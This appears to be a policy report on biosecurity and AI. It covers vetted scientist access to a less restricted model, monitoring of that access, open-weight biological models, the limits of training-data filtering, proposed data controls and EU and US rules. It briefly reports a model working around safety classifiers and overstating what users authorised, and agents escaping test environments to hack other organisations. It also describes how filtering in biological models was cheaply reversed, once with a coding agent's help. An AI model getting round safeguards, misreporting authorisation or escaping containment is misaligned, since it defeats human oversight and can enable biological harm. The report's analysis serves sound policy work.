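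People with bad intentions may be more likely to apply than others, which would make the programme riskier than this suggests. If a would-be attacker were ten times as likely to apply as another expert, 1,000 admissions would add about 0.001 attacks, still a tenth of the number expected from giving every expert the model. Attackers could also be less likely to apply, because they may not want to give a company their name, employer and research plan.

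However, keeping the group small also reduces the benefits. If the company picked 1,000 experts at random, it would lose 99% of the benefit along with 99% of the risk, so the risk per unit of benefit would stay the same. Vetting improves this ratio only if the people admitted are less dangerous or more useful than those left out. Companies have little ability to judge how dangerous applicants are, but they can judge usefulness fairly well by asking what a project is for and whether the public model would be enough. If the 1,000 scientists chosen this way produced 20% of the total benefit, the programme would get 20 times as much benefit per unit of risk as a random choice would.

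Applications should therefore cover why a scientist needs the less restricted model, as well as who the scientist is. Even an excellent researcher has little to gain from Mythos if the public model handles their work without trouble.

### Monitoring people who have permission

Vetting also makes misuse easier to trace. The company knows the name and employer behind each account, so an investigator who finds something worrying can ask the scientist or the institution about it. The company can do little more than ban an anonymous public account, and the user can then return under another name.

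Automated monitoring is harder to interpret for vetted users, because a virologist approved to do virology will have conversations that would look alarming from anyone else. Comparing the conversations with a description of the approved project is more informative. If a scientist who applied to work on a vaccine for one virus starts asking how to change another, the company has reason to ask why, even if each request looks harmless.

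A small group also makes human review practical. Suppose 1,000 vetted scientists each send 20 requests a day, and 1% of the requests seem unrelated to the approved project. Two staff members could review those 200 requests if each read 100 a day. In the earlier example of a million requests from the public, reading every flagged request took 100 people.

Honest scientists also change direction, since a good experiment often raises unexpected questions. A company that treated every change as suspicious would punish curiosity and might push scientists to describe their projects too broadly to be useful. A quick way to amend an approval would help with both problems.

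Anthropic keeps traffic for 30 days by default, but a research project can last years. Monitoring therefore has to catch a problem soon after it begins, because investigators may not be able to read the earlier traffic to see how the project developed. Keeping all traffic for longer would help them but would also leave more confidential research on the company's servers, where it could be stolen.

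The model's behaviour can also make the record less reliable. While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. An investigator reading such a record might blame the scientist for something the scientist never approved. The company needs a separate record of what the scientist permitted in long automated projects.

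### Who gets left out

The rules that make vetting manageable also favour large, established institutions. OpenAI requires a service agreement, which a pharmaceutical company probably has and a two-person start-up may not. Anthropic's early biology users were a selected group of US organisations. An independent researcher has no employer to vouch for them, and a small firm may have no safety officer to fill in the forms.

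Anthropic has done more to lower the price of its models for scientists than to give them access to less restricted ones. In August it offered scientists around the world 10,000 places on its ordinary subscription plan for a year. Standard places are free, and larger ones cost $15 a month. The head of the laboratory must be at an academic or nonprofit institution, which excludes start-ups and people who work alone. The offer also doesn't include Mythos, so a university laboratory in a poor country can get the public model for free and still have no access to the version that answers its virology questions.

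An excluded laboratory loses more in fields where the Opus models fall further short of Mythos. On Anthropic's protein design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, only slightly above Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, so an excluded protein designer may lose little. The gap is much wider on a benchmark of longer scientific computing tasks, where Anthropic reports scores of 58.7% for Opus 5.5 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. That benchmark covers many sciences, but the result suggests that people with long, complicated projects lose the most.

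Shutting out scientists in poorer countries could also harm everyone else. Some of them work where new diseases are most likely to appear, and a local team that understands an outbreak a week earlier protects people far away. Anthropic's experience in cybersecurity suggests that vetting can work across borders. The company extended Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of important software, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. A similar expansion in biology would be harder because the company would need to judge laboratories and safety rules it doesn't know. However, a university or public health agency with a good record could vouch for smaller partners.

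Excluding scientists also weakens security. In one of the September cases, some of the life scientists who reached Claude through another company's platform may have been ordinary researchers who wanted a good tool. When honest and dishonest users share the same hidden route, the developer can't tell them apart or contact them. If there were a lawful way to apply for access, some of the honest users would identify themselves, and the developer would have more reason to suspect those who stayed hidden.

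For now, the companies that sell the models decide which scientists count as legitimate. They have a commercial reason to approve large customers and little reason to spend days checking a small laboratory that will buy very little. They may also turn down anyone unusual, because approving one attacker would harm the company far more than rejecting a hundred honest scientists. Published criteria, a reason for each refusal and a right of appeal to someone outside the company would reduce these problems. They would also help dishonest applicants prepare, so some security checks would have to stay secret.

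### Testing the version that experts use

Developers usually test a model before release to learn how dangerous it is without safeguards and how well the public version's safeguards work. Under trusted access, by contrast, some of the safeguards are off, and the users are scientists with laboratories, colleagues, private data and months to spend. The teams in Anthropic's crop-protection exercise had 16 hours, which is too short to show whether a team that uses the model every day for half a year would learn to avoid its mistakes or continue to be hindered by them.

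A proper test would cover the programme as well as the safeguards that remain for vetted users, which may be as weak as the refusals SecureBio found in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside testers could apply with invented but believable credentials and see whether the company lets them in. Others could work from an approved account, drift from the stated project using harmless stand-ins for dangerous material, and measure how long the company takes to notice. Banks and computer networks already undergo tests of this kind. The company would learn whether its forms, monitoring and staff work together, which no benchmark of the model can measure.

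MCNAIR's call for an independent assessment of Mythos 5.1 is especially important because that version's vetted users are skilled enough to act on its best answers.

Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 page gives prices and benchmark scores but no figures for how many scientists have applied, how many the company has refused, how long they waited or how often it has found misuse. Companies could publish these figures without naming anyone. Breaking down refusals by country and type of institution would show who is being shut out. Comparing accepted scientists with similar ones still on the waiting list would give a rough measure of how much the stronger model speeds up research.

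Even a perfect safety record would be limited evidence that misuse is rare. Suppose 500 scientists use a less restricted model for a year and the company finds no misuse. Even if its monitoring would have caught every case, the true rate could be as high as one user in 170 a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. The worked example assumed that one expert in 100,000 has harmful intent. To rule out a higher rate than that from experience alone, a company would need about 300,000 users for a year without a case, far more than any vetting programme is likely to admit.

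## What changes when model weights or specialised biology tools are published?

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses nearly all the controls that vetted access depends on. It can't check who the users are or see what they ask, and users can remove the safety classifiers and train away the refusals. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) call robustly protecting such models an unsolved problem.

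Mistakes also last longer when weights are published. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that adds 0.01 attacks a year, and the developer discovers it three months after release. If the model runs only on the developer's systems, it can block the ability then, and the release has added 0.0025 attacks. Published copies continue to add 0.01 a year, which comes to 0.05 over five years, or 20 times as many. These numbers are invented, and the added risk would shrink once better tools replaced the model. But a developer that publishes weights needs to find such problems before release, because it can't block the ability in copies people already have.

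### What scientists gain from open weights

Open weights also solve several problems that vetting creates. A drug company can keep its unpublished work on its own computers, and an independent researcher or a university laboratory in a poor country can use the model without anyone's approval. Users pay no charge per question, although the largest models need expensive hardware. Another team can repeat an analysis years later with the same model, whereas a company may change or retire the version on its servers.

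Scientists have used this freedom with Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences that the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, built with NVIDIA and several universities and released in February 2025. The institute's review of the model's first year, *Evo 2*, reports more than 100,000 downloads from one website alone. Outside researchers have used the model to estimate how variants of a gene affect the risk of Alzheimer's disease and to classify genetic variants in farm animals. One team condensed it into a much smaller model for studying how DNA folds inside cells, which cut the time and memory needed by a factor of 500. This would have been much harder if the team could only have sent queries to Arc's servers.

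### General open-weight models in 2026

SecureBio estimates that open-weight language models are about four months behind closed ones in capability. Even the most cautious open-weight model in its BioTIER test refused fewer than half of the dangerous requests. SecureBio concludes that the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if a capable and permissive open model is freely available.

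This is a little too pessimistic, because a four-month delay helps if defenders use it. The delay may also be greater for long biology projects than for the tests behind the estimate. But an open-weight model's refusal rate matters less than how capable the model becomes after a determined user alters it.

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI altered the larger one to make it as capable in biology as it could. According to the model card, OpenAI judged that even this version fell short of its High threshold. This is a better test than checking how often the original model refuses. But the High threshold concerns help to novices, so a model can fall below it and still give trained biologists considerable help.

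Some developers also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Maiwald and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 as examples. Of the safeguards tried on open-weight models so far, this one has proved the most durable. Undoing it takes far more computing than undoing trained refusals, but the amount is still small. For a medium-sized language model, Maiwald and colleagues estimate the cost at less than $100 for someone who already has suitable data and the skill to use it.

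### Tools whose first users are specialists

Biosecurity researchers used to say that language models "raise the floor" by helping novices, while biological AI models "raise the ceiling" by helping experts design more dangerous pathogens. Biological models mainly help experts because it takes training to use them well, so a test of whether novices benefit would miss most of what these models can do.

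Developers of biological AI models usually publish the weights and rarely test for misuse first. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which found biosecurity tests before fewer than 2.5% of releases, although more than 100 researchers had endorsed a commitment to do such tests. Many biological models probably need little testing because they have nothing to do with pathogens, but a figure this low suggests that some risky ones are also released untested.

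Three of the best-known biological models had more careful releases, though their developers made quite different choices.

| Model | What outsiders can get | What the developers left out or blocked | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | Weights, code and training data, open to anyone | Viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | To prevent its use for bioweapons |
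| ESM3 | Weights of one small model; three sizes through the developer's own service | In the small open model, data on viruses and some proteins from dangerous organisms | Safety |
| AlphaFold 3 | Code for anyone; weights on request, for non-commercial use | Some viral proteins, on the public web server | Access for research and protection of commercial interests |

The Evo 2 team was the most open of the three. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* called the model the largest fully open AI model to date. The team left the viruses out of the training data to "preempt the use of Evo for the development of bioweapons", as quoted by Euronews (2026). It kept bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria, because they might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Scientists later used Evo 2 to design 285 bacteriophages, and 16 of them worked. When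 Arc tested the effect of the exclusion, the model did worse on human viruses, and attempts to make it produce proteins from dangerous viruses gave "effectively random" results.

As safeguards, EvolutionaryScale, the start-up that built the protein model ESM3, kept the larger models on its own service and published a small one trained on less data. *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* says the company removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does. According to The Decoder, experts who tested the open version judged that its benefits outweighed its risks. The team has since moved to Biohub, a nonprofit founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that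 utilize evolution* (2026) describes new open models from the same family, which produced laboratory-tested proteins that attach to five targets in cancer and immune disease.

### AlphaFold 3 and the protest over access

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs were the most restrictive. When they announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, scientists could use it only through a web server that did not predict how proteins behave in the presence of possible drugs. *Nature* published the paper without the code or weights, and researchers objected that they could not reproduce the results or build on them.

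People still disagree about whether biosecurity was a reason for DeepMind's restrictions on access to AlphaFold 3. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief appeared to suggest that it was, but ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece from a society of biochemists, points out that DeepMind never explicitly gave that reason. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst* reports that John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, said the company had consulted more than 50 experts and found that the benefits far outweighed the marginal biosecurity risk. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* gives a simpler explanation, which is that Isomorphic Labs uses AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs and the company wanted to protect that business while giving researchers some access.

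*Protein Set Transformer*, a paper on a different biological model, notes that the server does not allow predictions for certain viral proteins, a restriction that looks like a safety measure.

After the protest, DeepMind released the code and offered the weights to academics in November 2024. Applicants fill in a form, and Google DeepMind promises on its *AlphaFold 3* request page to answer within two or three business days, with the decision at Google's sole discretion. Only non-commercial organisations such as universities, nonprofits and government bodies qualify, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). This arrangement falls between open weights and a closed service. Google knows who received the weights and can refuse applicants, but it can't monitor how recipients use the model afterwards.

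Restricting AlphaFold 3's weights did not keep the ability scarce for long. In four months, three graduate students at MIT built Boltz-1, an open model that is just as accurate. Such quick replication is good when a tool has little potential for misuse, but with a dangerous tool it would mean that one developer's decision to withhold the weights delays access only briefly.

Smaller teams face the same choice with fewer resources. The *Protein Set Transformer* researchers kept viruses in their training data because they wanted to study viruses. They assessed the danger themselves and judged it low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the data infect humans. Their reasoning is sensible, but no outsider set the standard. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, wrote on LinkedIn that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data are risky, so some make their best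 guess.

### Does leaving out data work?

Developers exclude data on dangerous viruses because a model that was not trained on a virus should be bad at predicting how it will behave or designing a new version of it, and users cannot unlock an ability the model lacks. Early evidence from Evo 2 and ESM3 fitted this expectation. However, nobody had trained a second Evo 2 with the missing viruses included, so it was unclear how much ability the exclusion had removed.

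Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison with ESM-2, an older family of protein models. They trained models of five sizes, each with and without viral proteins in the data, and tested them on tasks such as predicting how a mutation changes a protein. Excluding viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, and the gap widened as the models grew. From the smallest model to the largest, those trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as the others at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. On all other proteins they improved 99% as much, so scientists who don't study viruses would lose almost nothing.

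Leaving out only the viruses that infect humans achieved much of the effect of a broader exclusion. For one of the larger models, this removed 0.11% of the training data. Leaving out all viruses and everything closely related removed 42 times as much data, but the loss of ability on viral proteins was only about 1.6 times as large.

However, the effect was easy to reverse. The researchers could restore the lost ability in even the largest model for less than $80 of computing time. The cost rose with model size, so excluding data might be an obstacle in much larger models, but today's biological models are fairly small. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes a separate study with a similar conclusion, that harmful knowledge can remain in a model despite filtering and people can recover it.

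The ESM-2 results could understate or overstate how well exclusion works. The researchers trained each model only once, and for less time than the original ESM-2, and longer training would probably have made exclusion more effective. Most of the measured loss in predicting mutations came from one family of viruses, and some other families showed hardly any. The tests also measured how well the models predict viral proteins, which may not correspond closely to the ability to cause harm. Still, the finding on durability is strong enough to act on. Exclusion makes the published model less useful to someone who downloads it and uses it unchanged, but does little to stop a specialist willing to alter it.

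### How coding agents weaken the safeguard

Even with enough money, altering a biological model used to require someone who understood both machine learning and biology. Righetti and colleagues, writing for GovAI, argue that coding agents (language models that write and run software over many steps) are removing this skill barrier too.

In a small test of this idea, Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no biology experience, spent a weekend in March trying to repeat earlier work in which experts had partly undone the exclusion in Evo 2. She used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which did the hard parts and never refused or asked what the work was for. The project cost about $760.

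This was a demonstration with one person and no comparison group. Lukosiute knew a great deal about AI, and she and the agent could draw on work published since the experts did theirs. In the harder of two tests, the model's improvement was not statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues also consider the altered Evo 2 a low risk, because other public models already do better on the relevant tasks. Even so, the direction seems clear, and agents are better now than they were in March.

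Coding agents could also help people build biological models from scratch, and no safeguard on an existing model would prevent that. How much they would help depends on whether the main obstacle is data or skill. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 would have cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 today, but the experimental data behind it took decades to collect and cost roughly $12 billion. If other problems in biology are similar, coding agents will change little while the data are missing, though they could matter a lot for a narrow but harmful task that needs only a small dataset. The researchers think data are probably a strong bottleneck but acknowledge real uncertainty.

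Righetti and colleagues recommend that developers of powerful dual-use tools stop relying on data exclusion alone and give access only to verified users. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organisation, proposes how to do this, with stricter checks on users for riskier tools. Righetti and colleagues also want the companies behind coding agents to test whether their models help people modify or build dangerous biological tools. The companies don't appear to do this systematically. Blocking such help without also blocking legitimate work would be difficult, because a vaccine researcher who adapts a biological model writes much the same code as someone with bad intentions.

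### Controlling the most hazardous data

If models are cheap to alter and increasingly easy to build, the training data may be the best thing left to control. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what a model could learn from each kind of data.

| Level | Data covered | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
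| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a record of who used what |
| 2 | Traits of viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users prove their identity |
| 3 | Traits such as how easily a virus spreads, for families likely to infect humans | Approval for each use |
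| 4 | Variants with enhanced traits, for families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance and the tightest security |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer that holds the data. They would run their software there and take away only results that someone had checked. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way.

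The rules would cover only new data and would apply to companies as well as to scientists with government grants. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write them. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues included the deadline and appeals because US committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary.

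After a 2025 conference at Asilomar in California, more than 100 researchers endorsed a general appeal to keep AI from helping to develop bioweapons. The appeal included a call for data controls, and the *Science* article *Biological data governance in an age of AI* presents its framework as an expansion of that appeal. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) slightly overstates the support by saying that the researchers endorsed the framework itself.

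Data controls could also make open models safer to publish. If the data needed to make a model dangerous are hard to get, its developer has less reason to worry about misuse of the weights. The ESM-2 experiments give this idea some support, because the models needed data from a family of viruses to predict that family well, and training on other families was not enough.

But the same experiments relied on public data, which no rule on new data can recall. Bloomfield and colleagues based their levels on the assumption that a model needs measurements of how a virus behaves to predict dangerous traits. They note that some models already predict how well a virus will do from its genetic sequence alone, and if that works widely, the levels will need revising. They also say that because data cross borders easily, the system can work in the long run only if every country with significant biology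 laboratories adopts similar rules. Secure computers powerful enough to train AI models are expensive, so small laboratories would need public money to use them.

In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposal raises the most practical objection, which is that the controls could delay urgent research. Scientists published the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories were studying how it enters human cells, and vaccine makers used the results to choose their designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that research would probably fall under level 3 or 4. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during a serious outbreak, but a panel would have had to decide whether to lift them in January, when nobody knew how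 serious this one would be.

An automatic exception would answer part of this objection. For example, the restrictions could lapse as soon as a health authority reports a new virus spreading between people, and return if the outbreak turns out to be small. This would sometimes release hazardous data unnecessarily, and nobody could take the data back. But once a virus is spreading, delaying a vaccine is probably the worse mistake, since someone who wants to cause an outbreak gains little from data on one that has already begun.

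### RAND's if-then framework

All of these measures have drawbacks, and the danger they address is partly in the future. Hattab notes that researchers still dispute how much biological AI lowers the barriers to misuse. In August, the RAND roadmap's lead author told Owens that AI had luckily not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. Strict rules now could therefore hold back useful research for little gain, but by the time there is clear evidence that a tool is dangerous, it could already be on thousands of computers.

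RAND's if-then framework is meant to avoid both mistakes. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in December, describes hazardous abilities that biological tools might acquire, sets a threshold for each, and links it to particular policy responses. It also lists steps policymakers can take beforehand so that a response is ready when needed. The RAND researchers proposed the framework because, they say, no existing system ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools, and current rules can't react to a new danger in close to real time.

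For example, a developer might commit that if its tool can design sequences that DNA suppliers' screening software tends to miss, it will give the suppliers early access and publish the weights only after they have updated their software. A tool without that ability would face no new restriction. This is more predictable for scientists than a general rule against risky models, and it gives officials a specific ability to test for.

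Others support the idea too. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* summarises an earlier workshop where experts strongly favoured linking concrete triggers to responses chosen in advance. Raj Panjabi, formerly the top biosecurity official at the White House, also calls for setting clear triggers before a crisis and thinks voluntary safeguards are not enough (Panjabi, 2026, in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*).

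The framework resembles the thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI set for themselves, but it addresses both governments and tool developers, and it concerns what a tool can do rather than whom it helps. That suits biological models, whose users are mostly experts. Like the companies' thresholds, it depends on someone testing the tool, which few developers do. Published weights have to be tested before release, because once people have downloaded a tool, a trigger can still prompt better DNA screening or work on vaccines but can't restrict the tool itself.

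In *The time window before biological AI spreads*, Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) propose making better use of the period before a model is released. When a test reveals a worrying ability, the developer would delay release, state in writing what must happen first, and let outside experts work with the model in the meantime. Those experts might improve DNA screening, check diagnostic tests or audit the developer's claims. The researchers suggest trying this on a few well-defined problems before a crisis makes it necessary.

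Trump and colleagues also share some of the scientists' concerns about closed models. A pause can protect a company's market position, and early access can go to a few well-connected institutions while the laboratories that would face an outbreak first wait. They would therefore include public health agencies and qualified groups abroad in early access, and require a public account of what changed during the pause. They expect a biological assessment to take weeks or months, and consider 30 days, a reasonable pause for software, a poor guide to how long it should last. A four-month assessment of a general language model would end at about the time a similar open-weight model became available.

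## What do governments require of developers?

Developers do not need permission to release a model with biology skills in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom. The EU comes closest to requiring permission, as it legally requires developers to assess and reduce the risk. In the US, developers volunteer their models for federal testing, and the binding federal rules on biology apply to scientists and the DNA they buy. The UK government tests models only when developers agree.

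| Rule | Who must follow it | When it applies | Can officials use it to stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models offered in the EU | Before and after release | Yes, by restricting the model's access to the EU market |
| California's transparency law | Large developers | Mostly at release and afterwards | No |
| US federal testing | Nobody; developers volunteer | Before release | No |
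| US policy on dangerous research | Institutions with federal research funding | Before an experiment | No |
| US policy on DNA screening | Buyers with federal research funding, and their suppliers | When someone orders DNA | No |
| UK government testing | Nobody; developers volunteer | Mostly before release | No |

### The EU's duties on biological risk

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. Their developers must assess and reduce biological risks. ASIS International's *EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers* reports that the official examples of systemic risk include lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons.

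A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Developers can rely on its safety and security chapter to meet their duties under the Act, according to the European Commission (2025). Developers that don't sign the Code have the same duties but must show compliance in some other way.

A developer that signs decides in advance which levels of risk it will accept. It then tests the model, adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It reports all this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, normally by the time of release. Afterwards it monitors the model and reports serious incidents. The developer must explain its decision but need not wait for the AI Office to approve it.

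The Code defines biological risk more broadly than most developers' own thresholds do. Its definition includes accidents, as well as making it easier for malicious people to develop weapons and increasing the harm those people could do. A model that helps a trained biologist design a more harmful weapon could therefore count, even if it doesn't help beginners.

### How much discretion developers keep

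Developers still have considerable freedom in how they evaluate, document and report these risks, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026. Their methods, baselines and formats differ, which makes the results hard to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, use tools from different years as baselines for their models. The AI Office also has little information about what a company does when it discovers a new biological risk.

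GovAI makes nine recommendations and prioritizes five. Under those five, developers would evaluate the biological risks of their trusted-access versions and set up procedures to monitor biological risks after release and report incidents. They would also report how well their safeguards withstand attempts at biological misuse, link each capability threshold to a named response, and report uplift in a standard format.

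The recommendation on trusted access matters most for models like Mythos 5. GovAI presents its recommendations as ways to meet existing duties, so it evidently thinks EU rules already cover trusted-access versions. In practice, evaluations have focused on ordinary public release.

A standard format for reporting uplift would make it easier to see when one company's test is weaker than another's, but it would not make a trial with ten participants more precise. Some of the recommendations also depend on the AI Office issuing new guidance or revising the Code.

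The AI Office is also paying for its own tests. In February, SecureBio (2026) announced that the Office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations as part of a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI. GovAI also belongs to the consortium, so it knows the system well but has an interest in more evaluation.

### What the Commission can enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate suspected breaches and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The Next Web reported in August that the Commission can also evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the EU market.

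The first case concerns hacking by AI agents, not biology. In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month or in January.

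The outcome could still matter for biology, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission adopts that view and it survives a challenge, officials could also examine how a company handles an unrestricted biology model before release. If not, they might have no authority over a failure like Anthropic's, in which thousands of contractors used its models without biology classifiers.

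### Biological models under EU law

Specialised biological models may fall outside these rules. Under the Act, experts can consider whether a model works with biological sequences when they decide if it poses a systemic risk. But the Commission's guidelines define a general-purpose model largely as one that was trained with more than 10²³ computing operations and can generate language, images or video. Melissa Hopkins, a policy researcher at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, pointed out this contradiction in Tech Policy Press. *Could biological AI slip through the regulatory gap?* (2025), from the law firm CMS, also describes a possible blind spot. A protein model could use far more computing than the guidelines require and still not qualify, because it produces proteins rather than language, images or video.

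*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) finds the Act's wording ambiguous. It maps what ESM3 can do onto the steps that lead to biological harm, and concludes that it would be desirable for the model's developer to have the full duties. This is a good argument for changing the guidelines, but a developer reading them today could reasonably conclude that it has no such duties.

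### Federal testing in the United States

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, sets the current federal policy on testing. Developers can choose to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order does not mention biology, so a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

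The order takes trusted access into account. The 30 days come before the first outside partners get the model. A review required only before public release could come months after vetted users had started working with a less restricted version. The government can also help choose the early partners. A similar arrangement would suit biology, but this part of the order is meant to protect software and infrastructure.

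The White House finalised the testing framework in August, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). It had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation separately tests models for biological risks and has hired SecureBio to develop evaluations. It can choose to test how much a model helps experts. But no federal rule requires developers to submit their models or act on the results.

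Congress has discussed going further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. A day later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation.

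### State transparency laws

The main binding US rules written for developers of these models come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must publish a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

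California's definition of catastrophic risk includes "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon. The phrase describes the quality of the help, so it applies whether the user is a student or a virologist. Developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from their own internal use of a model, which may begin long before release. But the law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times the figure in the EU guidelines. Today's specialised biological models are almost certainly too small to be covered. The law allows California to fine a company that breaks these rules, but not to block a model.

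Congress may override these state laws. The Senate draft would do so, and a bipartisan House draft would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate draft would replace the duty to publish with a much stronger power to block unsafe models. If Congress suspended state laws without imposing comparable federal duties, developers' own policies would be the main control.

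### Rules for scientists and DNA suppliers

The federal rules that deal most directly with experts apply to their experiments. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), released in July, ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) lists seven outcomes that can bring work under the ban, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or weakening the effect of a vaccine. Institutions must set up review bodies, scientists must declare that their proposals fall outside the ban, and a new independent board will review cases for all federal agencies.

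Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that some infectious disease experts fear the policy, which was due to take effect in mid-November, will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

The White House's new policy on high-risk life sciences research applies when scientists plan to make or alter a dangerous agent that they designed on a computer, but it treats purely computational research differently, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology. For now, a privately funded team can use a model to plan an experiment that the government would refuse to fund. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) had proposed that Congress extend federal oversight of dual-use research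 to computational work and private companies.

The policy could still help AI companies vet virologists who apply for access, because the companies could ask for their institution's review of the project.

On 5 November, the White House issued a screening policy for DNA suppliers that will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters with software that a federal agency has checked. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must also refuse any job that the screening software has not authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

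Screening applies to experts and beginners alike, but the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories and individuals. NTI, the security nonprofit, wants Congress to extend it to all suppliers and to have the screening software tested against AI-designed sequences. Bipartisan bills exist in both chambers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, notes that the industry supports binding rules. She also thinks foreign suppliers might adopt US standards to keep their American customers, although the UK, the EU and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

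### The export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has interrupted a release using export control law, which was written for other purposes. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using either model. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

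Fortune (2026) reported that the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. The government lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 was due to return worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5.

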